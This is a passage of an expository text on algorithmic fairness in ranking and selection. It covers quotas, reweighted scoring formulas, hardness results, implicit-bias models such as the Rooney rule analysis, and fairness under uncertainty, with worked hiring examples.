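All of these methods treat fairness as something separate from people's welfare, to be weighed against quality. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, compare this with a tradition in economics and philosophy that asks what society someone would choose without knowing which person they would be. Someone who dislikes risk would choose a society in which no group does badly. Liang and Lu express this as maximising

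the sum of p_g × φ(U_g) over all groups g,

where p_g is the group's share of the population, U_g is its average welfare and φ is an increasing function that flattens out, so that a gain counts for more in a group that is worse off.

In their example, a hospital knows only which of two equally large groups a patient belongs to. Most patients in one group need a treatment, and most in the other don't. Suppose "most" means 80% in each case. If the hospital treats everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, 80% of each group get the right decision. A common fairness constraint, equalised odds, requires patients with the same need to have the same chance of treatment in both groups. Because the hospital knows only a patient's group, it can satisfy this constraint only by treating both groups at the same rate, which gives 50% of patients the right decision on average.

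Here, the more we care about equality between groups, the worse the constraint looks. The unconstrained policy already serves both groups equally well, while most policies that satisfy the constraint don't. Relaxing the constraint doesn't help, because the unconstrained policy treats 100% of one group and 0% of the other, which violates any limit below 100 percentage points on the difference in treatment rates.

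Liang and Lu prove that for every accuracy measure, each of four common fairness constraints and every welfare function of the form above, there is some population on which the two approaches choose differently. They are therefore different rules, though like quotas and bonuses they may agree on many populations. If 80% of each group needed the treatment, for example, treating everyone would satisfy both.

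They suggest a broader formulation that covers both approaches, in which one maximises an increasing function of accuracy minus a penalty for unfairness. A strict constraint is then a penalty that is zero when the constraint holds and infinite when it doesn't. A suitable penalty for differences in welfare between groups gives the welfare approach.

The theorem applies only when the same decision can be good for some people and bad for others, as treatment is good for people who need it and bad for people who don't. It doesn't cover a company choosing interviewees if every applicant is better off with an interview than without one.

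## What is lost if everyone must be ranked by one formula?

With a quota or a bonus, the outcome for two people with the same score can depend on their groups. If the score combines several marks, an institution can avoid this by changing the weights on those marks, which may bring more protected candidates into the top k while everyone is still scored by the same formula. But some selections can't be produced by any set of weights, and the ones that can may lower quality more than a quota or bonus would.

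Suppose each of the company's scores is the average of a test mark and a mark for experience.

| Candidate | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 90 | 80 | 90 | 70 | 88 | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| Experience | 100 | 100 | 80 | 90 | 68 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Score | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 78 | 70 | 60 | 50 |

P1 and P2 have better test marks than experience marks, so they gain if the test counts for more. The table shows who gets an interview at each weight, with losses measured in the original scores.

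| Weight on the test | Top four | Protected candidates | Total loss | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.55 | N1, N2, N3, N4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 to 0.7 | N1, N2, N3, P1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | N1, N2, N3, P2 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Above 0.8 | N1, N3, P1, P2 | 2 | 22 | 20 |

Selecting two protected candidates now loses 22 points, compared with 17 under a quota. The quota selected N1, N2, P1 and P2. No weights can produce that selection, because N3 beats P1 on both marks and so outscores P1 under every formula that doesn't penalise good marks. No weights can produce a selection with three protected candidates either.

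This can also be an argument for a common formula. Liu, Zhang and colleagues object in *Fair Top-k Query on Alpha-Fairness* that methods such as FA\*IR can rank one candidate above another who is better on every attribute. N3 would have good reason to complain about losing an interview to P1. Under a common formula, N2 loses the interview instead, but only to people who score higher on the formula the company uses.

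### The legal motive

Cai gives a legal reason for changing the formula. Many methods adjust the selection after the scores are known, which can mean applying different criteria to different groups. Cai warns that this might invite a challenge like *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the 2009 Supreme Court case about New Haven's discarded promotion exam.

The Court's opinion supports reweighting less than this suggests. New Haven's contract with the firefighters' union weighted the written exam at 60% and the oral exam at 40%. The city pointed to testimony that weights of 30% and 70% would have let it consider three black candidates for the open posts. The Court found no evidence that those weights were equally valid, and added that changing the weights could well have violated the ban on altering test scores by race.

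The opinion does allow an employer to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of all races have a fair opportunity. The methods below, however, need candidates' marks to find fair weights, and those marks aren't available until after the test. The employer could use last year's marks, but the resulting formula might not be fair for this year's candidates.

A common formula avoids openly different treatment, but choosing its weights for their effect on racial groups may still be unlawful. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down admissions programmes that considered applicants' race. The same year, in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*, a federal appeals court upheld a selective public school's new race-neutral admissions criteria, although opponents argued that the school board had adopted them to change the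 racial mix. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion on disparate impact takes a stricter view of measures with that purpose.

### How the problem developed

A candidate with d marks is a point in d-dimensional space, and the weights are a direction in that space. The score is

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_d p_d,

where the p's are the candidate's marks and the w's are weights that add up to 1, none of them negative. The institution sets k, limits on each protected group's members in the top k, a reference formula, and how far each weight may move from it. The task is to find weights in that range whose top k meets the limits.

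In Cai's example, a college gives equal weight to school grades and an admissions test, and admits the top 500 applicants. Only 150 of them are women, but the college wants at least 200. An officer who wants roughly equal weights might search between 0.45 and 0.55 and find that 0.55 for grades and 0.45 for the test meets the target. If no weights in that range work, the officer has to reconsider either the range or the target.

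Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues introduced this kind of search in *Designing Fair Ranking Schemes* (2019), looking for the fair formula whose direction makes the smallest angle with the reference. Their method works with many kinds of fairness rule, but it must consider every pair of candidates. With three marks per candidate, Cai puts its worst-case running time at about n⁸ for n candidates.

In their 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues replace the limits with a measure of fairness. For each group, they take the difference between its share of the top k and its share of the pool, and ignore differences up to a tolerance α. They combine what remains into a single distance and find the smallest distance that any formula can achieve. Among the formulas that achieve it, they choose the one nearest the reference. This method always gives an answer, whereas fixed limits may be impossible to meet. But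 it puts fairness first, no matter how far the weights have to move, unless the institution raises the tolerance.

The paper's example has nine applicants for seven places, with marks for English, a graduate admissions test (the GRE) and school grades. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the college admits one of the three women and two of the four African-Americans. Moving 0.05 of the weight from grades to the GRE brings in an African-American woman, which puts both groups' shares within a tolerance of 0.1. The paper gives weights of 0.33, 0.51 and 0.16, a much larger change than is needed for its data. The small shift is enough because GRE marks are above 300 and grades are at most 4. Cai rescales every mark to run from 0 to 1, which makes the weights easier to compare.

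Cai's 2025 paper goes back to using limits, with one protected group, and accepts any fair formula within the permitted range. The 2026 paper allows several groups and seeks the fair formula closest to the reference. Unlike the 2024 method, both consider every way of breaking ties at the cut-off.

### Why the top k changes only at certain weights

With two marks, each candidate's score is a straight line when plotted against the weight on the test. P1's line rises from 68 to 88 and N4's falls from 90 to 70, and they cross at a weight of 0.55. Two candidates can change places only where their lines cross, so eight candidates, who form 28 pairs, can have at most 28 weights at which the ranking changes. Most crossings don't affect who gets an interview, because the top four changes only when a candidate in it changes places with one outside it. This happens three times in the company's pool.

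For two marks, Cai's method follows these changes directly:

1. Start at one end of the permitted range and sort the candidates into the top k and the rest.
2. Find the next weight at which the lowest line in the top k meets the highest line outside it.
3. Swap those two candidates and update the number of protected members.
4. Stop when the number is within the limits, or at the end of the range.

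The program tracks the lowest and highest lines with a tree arranged like a knockout tournament draw, so it can skip most crossings within each set.

With three marks, the lines become planes and the possible weights fill a triangle, which divides into regions that each have their own top k. Crossing a border usually replaces one person. Cai's method starts from the reference formula's top k and tries each swap of one member for one outsider. A linear programme checks whether any permitted weights make the new set the top k. If so, the method explores that set's neighbours too. The method works best for short lists because there are fewer sets to explore when k is small.

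### A different method for longer lists

For larger k, Cai describes the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear programme, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each candidate c gets a variable x(c), which is 1 for people in the top k and 0 for everyone else. With marks between 0 and 1 and a cut-off score λ, the programme requires

−1 ≤ score(c) − λ − x(c) ≤ 0.

If someone scores above the cut-off, x(c) must be 1, because 0 would make the middle expression positive. If they score below it, x(c) must be 0, because 1 would make the expression less than −1. Someone exactly at the cut-off can have either value, so the programme allows every way of breaking ties. Two more conditions require the x's to add up to k and the protected group's x's to add up to a number within the limits.

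A commercial solver then looks for weights that meet all the conditions. It has no useful worst-case guarantee, but in Cai's tests it slowed down less than the swap search as k grew.

### How hard is the search?

The difficulty depends mainly on the number of marks. This table covers one protected group, and the lower bounds apply when k is a fixed share of the pool.

| Marks per candidate | Guaranteed running time | Lower bound |
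|---|---|---|
| 2 | n × k^(1/3) × log n | None proved |
| 3 | n × k^(3/2) × (log n)⁴ | About n², if the geometry problem below takes that long |
| d, fixed at 4 or more | n^⌊d/2⌋ × k^⌈d/2⌉ | n^(d−1), in a restricted model of computation |
| No fixed limit | – | NP-hard |

The bound for three marks comes from the geometry problem of deciding whether any three of n points in a plane lie on one line. Cai turns each point (x, y) into two candidates with opposite marks, (x, y, 1) and (−x, −y, −1). The only protected candidate has zero for every mark, so it always scores zero.

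For any weights, one member of each pair scores above zero and the other below, unless the pair's point lies on the line that the weights define, in which case both score zero. If three points lie on that line, only n − 3 candidates score above zero, and the protected candidate can take a place in the top n − 2 through a tie. If no three points share a line, at least n − 2 candidates always score above zero and fill all the places. (Weights can't be negative, so the full proof repeats the construction with mirror images of the points.) A fast search for fair weights would therefore also be a fast test of whether any three points lie on a line.

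Cai's bound assumes the 3SUM hypothesis, which rules out a fast test for points on a line. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted that hypothesis in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). A fast algorithm for 3SUM doesn't by itself give a fast line test, because the known reduction turns 3SUM problems into line problems, not the reverse. The link in Cai's proof between the line test and the search for fair weights still holds, but the 3SUM hypothesis no longer supports the claim that either needs about n² steps.

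The other two bounds don't depend on 3SUM. The bound of n^(d−1) holds only for algorithms that use a limited kind of comparison, so a different kind of algorithm might be faster. The NP-hardness proof starts from the problem of finding the largest set of points in a network with no two linked. It uses one more mark than the network has points, so it has little bearing on an employer with five or six criteria. With many overlapping groups, ties make the problem NP-hard even for two marks.

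Looser limits don't make the worst case easier. Cai shows that by adding candidates who are certain to be selected or certain to be rejected, one could still solve the hard cases with an algorithm that only handles limits with some slack on either side. This doesn't work for very small k, because it would need too many extra candidates. The method for short lists relies on this exception.

### The nearest weights or the smallest loss?

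Cai's 2026 paper compares two ways to measure how far a fair formula departs from the reference. The weight difference is the sum of the absolute changes in the weights. The utility loss is the percentage by which the total score of those selected falls short of the best possible total, with everyone scored by the reference formula.

Cai's example has five candidates, here called A to E, and two places. The reference formula gives both marks equal weight.

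| Candidate | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mark | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Second mark | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Score with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.525 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Score with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.9 |

With equal weights, E takes one place and A or B takes the other, for a sum of 1.45. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, C and D tie for the second place. The weight difference is 0.2 whichever is chosen, but under the reference formula, E and C add up to 1.425, a utility loss of 1.7%, while E and D add up to 1.4, a loss of 3.4%. If both pairs meet the limits, Cai uses the smaller loss.

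The measures also differ in how stable the resulting formula is. Suppose C and D are protected and one of them must be selected. C ties with B for second place when the first mark's weight is about 0.556, and stays in the top two until that weight reaches 0.6. Minimizing the weight difference sets this weight at 0.556, where a slight move back towards equal weights removes C. The utility loss is the same from 0.556 to 0.6, so an institution using that measure can choose the midpoint, about 0.578, where small changes in the weights don't alter the selection.

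With two marks, the utility loss never falls as the weights move further from the reference in one direction. If P1 overtakes N4 only after the weight on the test has risen, N4 must have scored at least as high as P1 at the reference, so replacing N4 with P1 can't raise the total under the reference weights. In the company's pool, the total loss rises from 0 to 2, then 10, then 22. The first fair formula in each direction is therefore the best in that direction by both measures, and the measures can differ only on which direction is better.

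### How often does a nearby fair formula exist?

Cai tested the methods on two datasets. The COMPAS data covers 7,214 defendants, with six marks based on criminal and jail records. The other dataset has the mathematics, physics and chemistry marks of 384,977 students who took the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. For each dataset, Cai drew 50 reference formulas at random and looked for a fair formula near each unfair one.

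| Data | Limits on the protected group | Permitted change in each weight | Unfair formulas repaired | Average smallest utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, top 50 | 40–60% African-American | 0.025 | 3 of 44 | 0.09% |
| | | 0.05 | 8 of 44 | 0.35% |
| | | 0.075 | 18 of 44 | 2.16% |
| Indian exam, top 100 | 9–41% women | 0.025 | 1 of 48 | 0.02% |
| | | 0.05 | 3 of 48 | 0.02% |
| | | 0.075 | 4 of 48 | 0.03% |

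The losses, which look tiny, cover only the formulas that Cai could repair. Most unfair formulas had no fair one nearby. In the Indian exam, women were 25.5% of the students, and usually no nearby formula met even a minimum of 9%. A quota could always have met that minimum, though possibly at a much greater loss. If one group has lower marks in all three subjects, changing the balance between the subjects can't help that group much.

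In the COMPAS tests, the share of African-Americans in the repaired selections was close to the upper limit of 60%, so most of the repairs seem to have reduced the number selected. With additional limits for men and for African-American men, 45 of the 50 formulas were unfair, and Cai could repair 16 of them with changes of up to 0.075.

These experiments mainly tested speed. With two marks, the 2025 method was over 40 times faster than an improved version of Asudeh and colleagues' method on the larger dataset. With more marks, the older method rarely finished within the 20-hour limit. On the Indian exam, with changes of at most 0.01, the swap search was 4,222 times faster and the mixed-integer programme 3,598 times faster. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, because the new methods used 64 threads and the old one used a single thread. In separate tests, using 64 threads alone made the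 swap search about 50 times faster.

On a single thread, the swap search took about 25 minutes on average to select 50 people from the COMPAS data and 67 seconds to select 100 students. With 128 threads, these times fell to about 15 seconds and less than one second. With all six COMPAS marks, the search exceeded the time limit once k reached 70, but the mixed-integer programme still finished.

### Why a fixed score can't suit every list

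A bonus is more flexible than a common formula because it can give equally qualified people from different groups different scores. But *Scoring Is Not Enough* (Singh, Kash and Ohannessian, 2026) proves that even such scores can't reach every optimal trade-off between quality and fair exposure, because the institution fixes each person's score without knowing who else will be on the list.

In their model, a search engine ranks everyone in each list of results. Each person's benefit is the attention their position receives multiplied by their relevance. Quality is the sum of these benefits, and unfairness is the absolute difference between the two groups' average benefits. The engine maximises a weighted sum of high quality and low unfairness, averaged over many lists. A score may depend on a person's relevance and group, and the engine has exact data on both, so poor data doesn't explain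 the result.

In the counterexample, two searches each return four people, all with a relevance of 1, so every order has the same quality and only unfairness matters. A fixed score can then either always put the protected group first or always put it last. The table shows the unfairness of each order, using the same DCG attention weights as before.

| People in the search results | Protected group first | Protected group last | Best order |
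|---|---|---|---|
| 1 protected, 3 unprotected | 0.479 | 0.280 | 0.013 (protected candidate second) |
| 3 protected, 1 unprotected | 0.280 | 0.479 | 0.013 (unprotected candidate second) |

When the lone member of the smaller group is ranked first, that person gets far more attention than the average member of the larger group. Putting the larger group first is therefore better, but which group is larger changes from search to search. The best order puts the lone member second, because second place gets about as much attention as the other three places do on average.

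Singh and colleagues prove that such a case exists whenever fairness has any weight. The proof excludes some patterns of attention, such as one that falls by the same amount from each place to the next, because then the two orders are equally unfair. For lists of nine drawn evenly from two equally relevant groups, they calculate that every fixed score's average unfairness is at least 0.05 above the best possible. In simulations, the gap was about six times as large, because the best ranking can mix the groups, which a fixed score can't do. The gap shrinks as the groups' relevance diverges, because quality then increasingly decides the order.

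Adding random noise to each person's score doesn't solve the problem. Because the noise is independent for each person, there is always some chance that everyone in one group ranks above everyone in the other when the reverse order would be fairer. A ranker that uses the whole list could reverse the order in only those cases, which would lower the average unfairness.

This argument measures unfairness in each list before averaging. Singh and Joachims's 2018 method instead averages exposure before comparing groups, so an advantage in one list can offset a disadvantage in another. Singh and colleagues also test a version that adds up benefits over all searches before comparing them. When quality and fairness have equal weight, the best fixed score achieves 6.47 and a linear programme 6.61. At two settings that favour quality, the programme does slightly worse than the best fixed score, so its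 results can't all be optimal, because those rankings were also available to it. But it found better rankings at most of the other settings, so fixed scores fall short there too.

### What can a search over the whole list recover?

The alternative is to estimate relevance first and account for fairness when ordering each list. Singh and colleagues test two ways to do this. The greedy method fills the list from the top. For each place, it tries the most relevant person left in each group and keeps whichever gives the better trade-off between relevance and fairness so far. Beam search does the same but keeps several unfinished lists, four in the main test, so a choice that looks worse at first can still end up in the final list. Both methods are fast and keep the members of each group in order of estimated relevance.

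For the main test, Singh and colleagues invented five types of people, with relevance from 1 to 5 and group membership alternating from one type to the next. Each list had eight people drawn at random from these types. The test was small enough to check every order of each list and all 120 ways of ranking the five types by a fixed score. They also trained a model with random noise on 50,000 lists.

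The trained model and the best fixed score both fell well short of the best possible rankings. They did almost exactly as well as each other, so poor training doesn't explain the gap. The greedy method came close to the best rankings when quality had more than half the weight. Beam search came close over a wider range of weights but missed some of the best orders when fairness dominated.

The COMPAS test used 4,534 people in lists of ten, with African-American and white defendants as the two groups. Relevance was a violence risk score from 1 to 10, which here the program had to predict from other data. Beam search again gave the best trade-offs overall. The greedy method matched it when quality had more than half the weight, and the trained scores were no better than either method when quality had at least a fifth of the weight.

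This second result is weaker evidence against fixed scores, because the greedy method and beam search used relevance predictions from gradient boosting, a flexible model, while the trained scores came from a simpler linear model. In a test with film ratings, the two approaches did about equally well when both used linear models, and the list-based methods did better only with gradient boosting. Some of the list-based methods' advantage in the COMPAS test may therefore come from better predictions. The test with invented people doesn't have this problem, because each person's relevance was known.

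### Fairness measures outside the theorem

The theorem concerns differences in the benefit that groups get from their places. It doesn't cover fairness measures of the score itself, such as a rule that nobody should be able to guess a person's group from their score. Singh and colleagues think a fixed score may be enough to reach the best trade-offs for such measures. Their model also ranks everyone, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to limits on how many members of a group are in the top k. For two separate groups, a fixed bonus gives the best selection under a cap on selection loss in every pool.

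The theorem also holds only if the lists vary. If the company ranks its eight applicants only once, it can reproduce any order it likes by giving first place a score of 8, second place 7 and so on. But it would have to choose those scores after seeing the applicants, so they would not come from a rule it could announce in advance.

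## What if the scores are biased or uncertain?

All the losses so far compare observed scores. If those scores understate one group's quality, a quota that appears to lower the quality of the chosen set can actually raise it. Suppose every protected candidate's true score is 1.2 times the observed one, and the other scores are accurate. The true scores are then 93.6 for P1, 84 for P2, 72 for P3 and 60 for P4.

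| Protected candidates required | Observed total loss | True summed score | True total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 350 | 13.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 363.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | 362.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 47 | 344.6 | 19 |
| 4 | 92 | 309.6 | 54 |

A quota of one selects N1, N2, N3 and P1, the best set by true score. A quota of two selects a set that is almost as good. Because the loss budget counts only observed points, setting it to zero rules out both sets and keeps the company at 350.

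Biased scores also distort the measured ordering loss. The list N1, P1, N2, N3 has an observed ordering loss of 12 but no true ordering loss, because its true scores fall from top to bottom. The list N1, N2, N3, P1 has no observed ordering loss, but its true ordering loss is 8.6.

A reserved place improves the selection only if the newcomer's true score exceeds that of the person they replace. For the first reserved place, P1's true score must be more than 80/78 times the observed one, so an understatement of 3% is enough. The required factor rises to 85/70, or 1.21, for the second place, 1.5 for the third and 1.9 for the fourth.

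### When does reserving one place raise true quality?

The company can't do this calculation because it doesn't know the true scores. *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) instead examines whether reserving a place improves the selection on average, before anyone has applied. Implicit bias means unconscious attitudes that distort how people judge members of a group.

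- There are n majority applicants and αn protected ones, with α at most 1.
- Each applicant's true potential is an independent draw from the same power law, in which the chance of a value of at least t is t^(−(1+δ)) for t ≥ 1. When δ is small, a few people are far better than everyone else, as with scientists' citation counts.
- The committee judges majority applicants correctly but divides the potential of protected applicants by β, which is greater than 1.
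- It picks the k applicants who seem best. If all of them are from the majority, the Rooney rule makes it replace the weakest with the best protected applicant.

In the simplest case, the committee fills two places and its bias is infinite, so it prefers every majority applicant to every protected one. If the best majority applicant has an expected potential of z, the second best has δ/(1+δ) × z and the best protected applicant has about α^(1/(1+δ)) × z, where α is the size of the protected group relative to the majority. With δ = 1, the second-best majority applicant has half the expected potential of the best, and the best protected applicant exceeds that if the protected group is more than about a quarter as large as the majority. Reserving a place for a protected applicant then raises the expected total potential of the two people selected.

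With weaker bias, the committee's decision also contains some information. It passed over a protected applicant with potential X for a majority applicant with potential Y because X/β was below Y, and one possible reason is that X really was lower. The proof therefore compares the expected values of X and Y given that X < βY. Write s for δ/(1+δ) and c for α/β^(1+δ). With two places and many applicants, reserving one raises expected true quality exactly when

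α^(1/(1+δ)) × [(1 + c)^(1+s) − c^(1+s) − (1 + s) × c^s] > s.

The left side grows with β, so for each α and δ, the rule either helps once the bias exceeds some minimum or never helps. Kleinberg and Raghavan also give a formula for more places. With δ = 1, the two formulas give these minimum values of β.

| Protected group's size relative to the majority | Two places | Four places |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.85 | 1.30 |
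| Half | 2.86 | 1.50 |
| A quarter | Never | 2.06 |

Extra places can't turn the rule from helpful to harmful, because the person who leaves is then further down the majority's list.

At the company's bias of 1.2, with equal groups and four places, the rule slightly lowers expected quality in this model. When it changes the selection, the person added is on average about 6% weaker than the person replaced, and has a 48% chance of being stronger. In the company's own pool, the reserved place gains 13.6 points because P1 is close to the cut-off. A rule that raises quality in one pool may therefore not raise it on average, and vice versa.

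Whether the rule helps also depends on the distribution, in a way that is hard to guess. With α = 0.3, β = 10 and two places, the rule helps when δ is 1 but not when it is 0.5 or 3. At 0.5, applicants differ so much that a tenfold bias reverses fewer comparisons than at 1. At 3, applicants are so alike that the second best of a large group usually beats the best of a small one.

Exam marks have a maximum, so a power law doesn't describe them. Kleinberg and Raghavan also study bounded scores, with two equally large groups and two places. They prove that the rule raises expected quality if there are enough applicants and the bias keeps every protected applicant's perceived score below some level short of the maximum. With that many applicants, both groups have people whose true scores are close to the maximum, and the best member of one group is on average slightly better than the second best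 of the other.

### Rankings under the same bias

*Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) extends the model to rankings. A protected candidate's observed score is their true score multiplied by a factor β below 1, so the company's bias corresponds to β = 1/1.2, or about 0.83. The institution ranks people by observed score, subject to a minimum number of protected candidates in every prefix, and the paper evaluates the ranking by true score.

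Their first theorem is that for any set of true scores, some prefix minimums recover the best true ranking, however strong the bias. In the proof, the minimum for each prefix is the number of protected candidates the best true ranking has there. For the company, the minimums are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Filling the list greedily by observed score while meeting these minimums gives N1, P1, N2, N3, which is the best true ranking. This works because the bias is the same for everyone in the protected group, so it doesn't change their order within the group.

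But an institution would need the true scores to work out these minimums. Celis and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both groups' true scores come from the same distribution. Ranking candidates by true score then puts the groups in random order. If a fraction α of the candidates are protected, the first k places contain αk of them on average, and large shortfalls are rare. This suggests a simple rule that requires at least αk protected candidates in the first k places, for every k.

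Their main theorem shows that this rule recovers almost all the lost quality for a list of n people, under these conditions:

- true scores are uniform between 0 and 1;
- each group has at least n members;
- the weight of a place falls by smaller and smaller steps down the list, and no single place has a large share of the total weight.

DCG weights meet the last condition, so the expected loss relative to the best true ranking shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The minimums don't depend on β, so they can be set without estimating the bias. For example, suppose each group has 500 candidates and there are 100 places of equal weight. If the bias is strong enough to exclude the protected group, the expected total true score is about 90 without the constraint and about 95 with it, which is close to the best possible.

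Celis and colleagues tested the rule on the Indian entrance exam data that Cai also used. They treated the marks as true scores, multiplied women's scores by a half or a quarter to simulate bias, and selected lists of 100 from simulated pools of 1,000 candidates. Requiring a minimum share of women, up to their share of the pool, raised the true quality of the list, and the best minimum brought it close to the optimum. Results were similar for scientists' citation counts, which have a much longer tail.

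### What if the bias is absent, misjudged or uneven?

If there is no bias, the observed losses are the true losses, and the company loses 17 points under a quota of two. In the simulations without bias, the constraint made little difference unless the minimum was very high. A proportional minimum causes little loss in that case because an unbiased list would usually come close to meeting it anyway.

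That depends on the groups being equally skilled. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* calls this assumption the "We're All Equal" worldview, in which true skill is independent of group and any difference in perceived scores comes from bias. An institution that sees only the perceived scores can't check whether the assumption holds.

Even a small departure from the assumption can change the best minimum. In another test, Celis and colleagues assumed that the exam understated women's ability, and raised women's marks until their average matched men's. Reserving between 11% and 19.4% of 10,000 university places for women then raised the average true score, and the best share was 15%. A minimum of 25%, matching women's share of the candidates, would have lowered it. This is probably because women's marks were less spread out than men's, so fewer women were at the very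 top even after the correction.

An institution could instead correct the scores. Multiplying the protected candidates' scores by 1.2 would give the company the best true set. But if it overestimated the bias and multiplied by 1.6, it would select three protected candidates and lose 19 true points, or 47 if there were no bias. With a minimum of two protected candidates, it would lose 1 point with the bias and 17 without it. Minimums also work against an evaluator who deliberately gives one group very low scores, which no fixed correction would fix. However, Celis and colleagues point out that a manager determined not to hire someone from a group can still reject everyone on the shortlist.

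Bias that differs within a group is harder to handle. Suppose P1's score of 78 is accurate, but P2, who was scored 70, has a true score of 91. The best set by true score is N1, N2, N3 and P2, with 361 points. No quota for the whole group selects this set, because P1 has the higher recorded score and is always picked before P2. A quota of one gives 348 points, which is worse than no quota, and a quota of two gives 354.

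If the gap between scores and true values depends on the group, separate limits for each group can help. Celis and colleagues assume that biases multiply, so if women's scores are 90% of their true value and Black candidates' scores are 80%, Black women's are 72%. Their first theorem also covers such overlapping groups. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) argues for constraints on the intersections themselves.

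Bias is not necessarily a fixed factor, either. *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025) reports an experiment in which evaluators could choose how much information to gather about each candidate. Those who chose to gather none had the most biased first impressions. Candidates who looked weak were six percentage points less likely to pass if their group was at a disadvantage than if the two groups were equal. Bias may also fade as a panel gains experience. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) studies whether repeated use of the rule could reduce bias in this way.

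### Can past decisions reveal the bias?

Kleinberg and Raghavan show how to estimate β from a record of hires. If an employer hires one person a year for m years, and N of them are from the protected group, the most likely value is

β = ((m/N − 1) × α)^(1/(1+δ)).

With equally large groups and 20 protected hires in 100 years, the formula gives 2 if δ is 1, but 1.41 if δ is 3. The same record therefore gives quite different estimates, depending on how unequal people's potential is. The formula also counts the whole shortfall as bias, because the model assumes that the groups are equally good.

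Comparing the people hired doesn't reliably show how biased an employer is either. A more biased employer's protected hires can be worse on average, even though they had to pass a harder test. In an example from Kleinberg and Raghavan, one protected and one majority candidate apply each year, each equally likely to be worth 1, 5, 9 or 13. An employer who hires the protected candidate only if they are more than twice as good gets protected hires worth 10 on average. One who requires them to be more than three times as good gets an average of 9, because the stricter rule excludes the case of 13 against 5. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) shows that the averages can also differ between groups without any bias, if the groups' true scores have different means or spreads.

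### Giving people the chance they may deserve

A score can be right on average and still be inaccurate for an individual. N4 scored 80 and P1 scored 78, so a ranking by score always puts N4 ahead of P1. But if each true score is normally distributed around the observed one with a standard deviation of 5, P1 has a 39% probability of being the better candidate.

Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, propose that P1 should come first 39% of the time. Their rule starts from a probability distribution over everyone's true merit, given the evidence. For every candidate and every k, it requires

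chance of being placed in the top k ≥ φ × chance of belonging in the top k.

The institution chooses φ between 0 and 1. With φ = 0, it can rank by expected merit, which gives the highest expected quality. With φ = 1, each person's chance of selection must equal their chance of truly belonging in the top k. This is because both sets of chances add up to k across all candidates, so raising one person's chance of selection above that level would push someone else's below it. Thompson sampling achieves this by drawing one possible true score for each person and ranking everyone by the draws. If N4 and P1 compete for one place, this lowers expected merit by 0.39 × 2, or about 0.8 points. With φ = 0.5, P1 needs only a 19% chance of selection, and the loss is halved.

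A simple way to reach an intermediate φ is to use Thompson sampling with probability φ and the ranking by expected merit otherwise. A linear programme like the one for fair exposure, with the rule above as its constraint, often does better. Singh and colleagues give an example with two equally valuable places and three candidates. One candidate is certainly worth 1, and the others are each worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. The linear programme can keep the highest expected quality, 1.5, up to φ = 12/13 by always giving the certain candidate one of the two places. The Thompson sampling mixture loses quality at any φ above zero. Solving the programme is practical for several hundred candidates.

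The rule doesn't use group membership, so any protection for a group has to come from the probability distribution. If a university thinks wealthy applicants' test scores overstate their ability, it should build that assumption into the distribution, where others can examine and dispute it. A biased distribution will produce a biased lottery.

Full fairness can greatly reduce expected merit. In another example from Singh and colleagues, an employer knows that the only majority candidate is worth 1. It also knows that one of n minority candidates is worth slightly more and the others are worth nothing, but it can't tell which one is best. The best candidate is certainly in the minority, so with φ = 1 the employer must pick one of the n at random. If there are ten, the expected merit is about 0.1, compared with 1 for the majority candidate. Singh and colleagues see a benefit in this, because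 it gives the employer a strong reason to find out more about the minority candidates. An employer who maximised expected merit would gain almost nothing from doing so.

The rule also depends only on who is better, not on how much better they are. A researcher with a 1% chance of a huge breakthrough gets a grant 1% of the time, even if the breakthrough would be worth a thousand ordinary projects. Singh and colleagues reply that a funder who wants breakthroughs should define merit as the probability of achieving one.

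In their tests, making rankings fair reduced their usefulness only slightly. They ranked films from the MovieLens dataset, using 10% of the ratings to estimate each film's average. Full fairness lowered NDCG by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2% under the most extreme settings they tried. They then built a system that recommended papers to people attending the 2020 KDD conference on data mining. They randomly assigned 213 users to the ordinary ranking and 248 to the fair one. The fair ranking roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest band of exposure. Users in both groups looked at about 10.8 pages of recommendations.

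No difference in how people used the system was statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the fair ranking was as useful to them. Users with the fair ranking read 28% fewer abstracts and saved almost twice as many bookmarks, and the sample was too small to tell whether either difference was real. Recommending a second-choice paper also matters much less to a reader than hiring a second-choice candidate does to an employer.

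### When one group's scores are less certain

Evaluators often know less about one group than another. *When Should a Principal Delegate to an Agent in Selection Processes?* (2025) gives the example of students from small universities whose transcripts are hard to interpret, and models their scores as noisier. Emelianov and colleagues use a similar model, in which both groups' scores are right on average but the decision-maker doesn't realise that one group's scores are noisier.

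Which group gains depends on how the institution uses the scores. Suppose true quality has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, so 6.7% of each group have a true quality of at least 85. The measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 in one group and 15 in the other.

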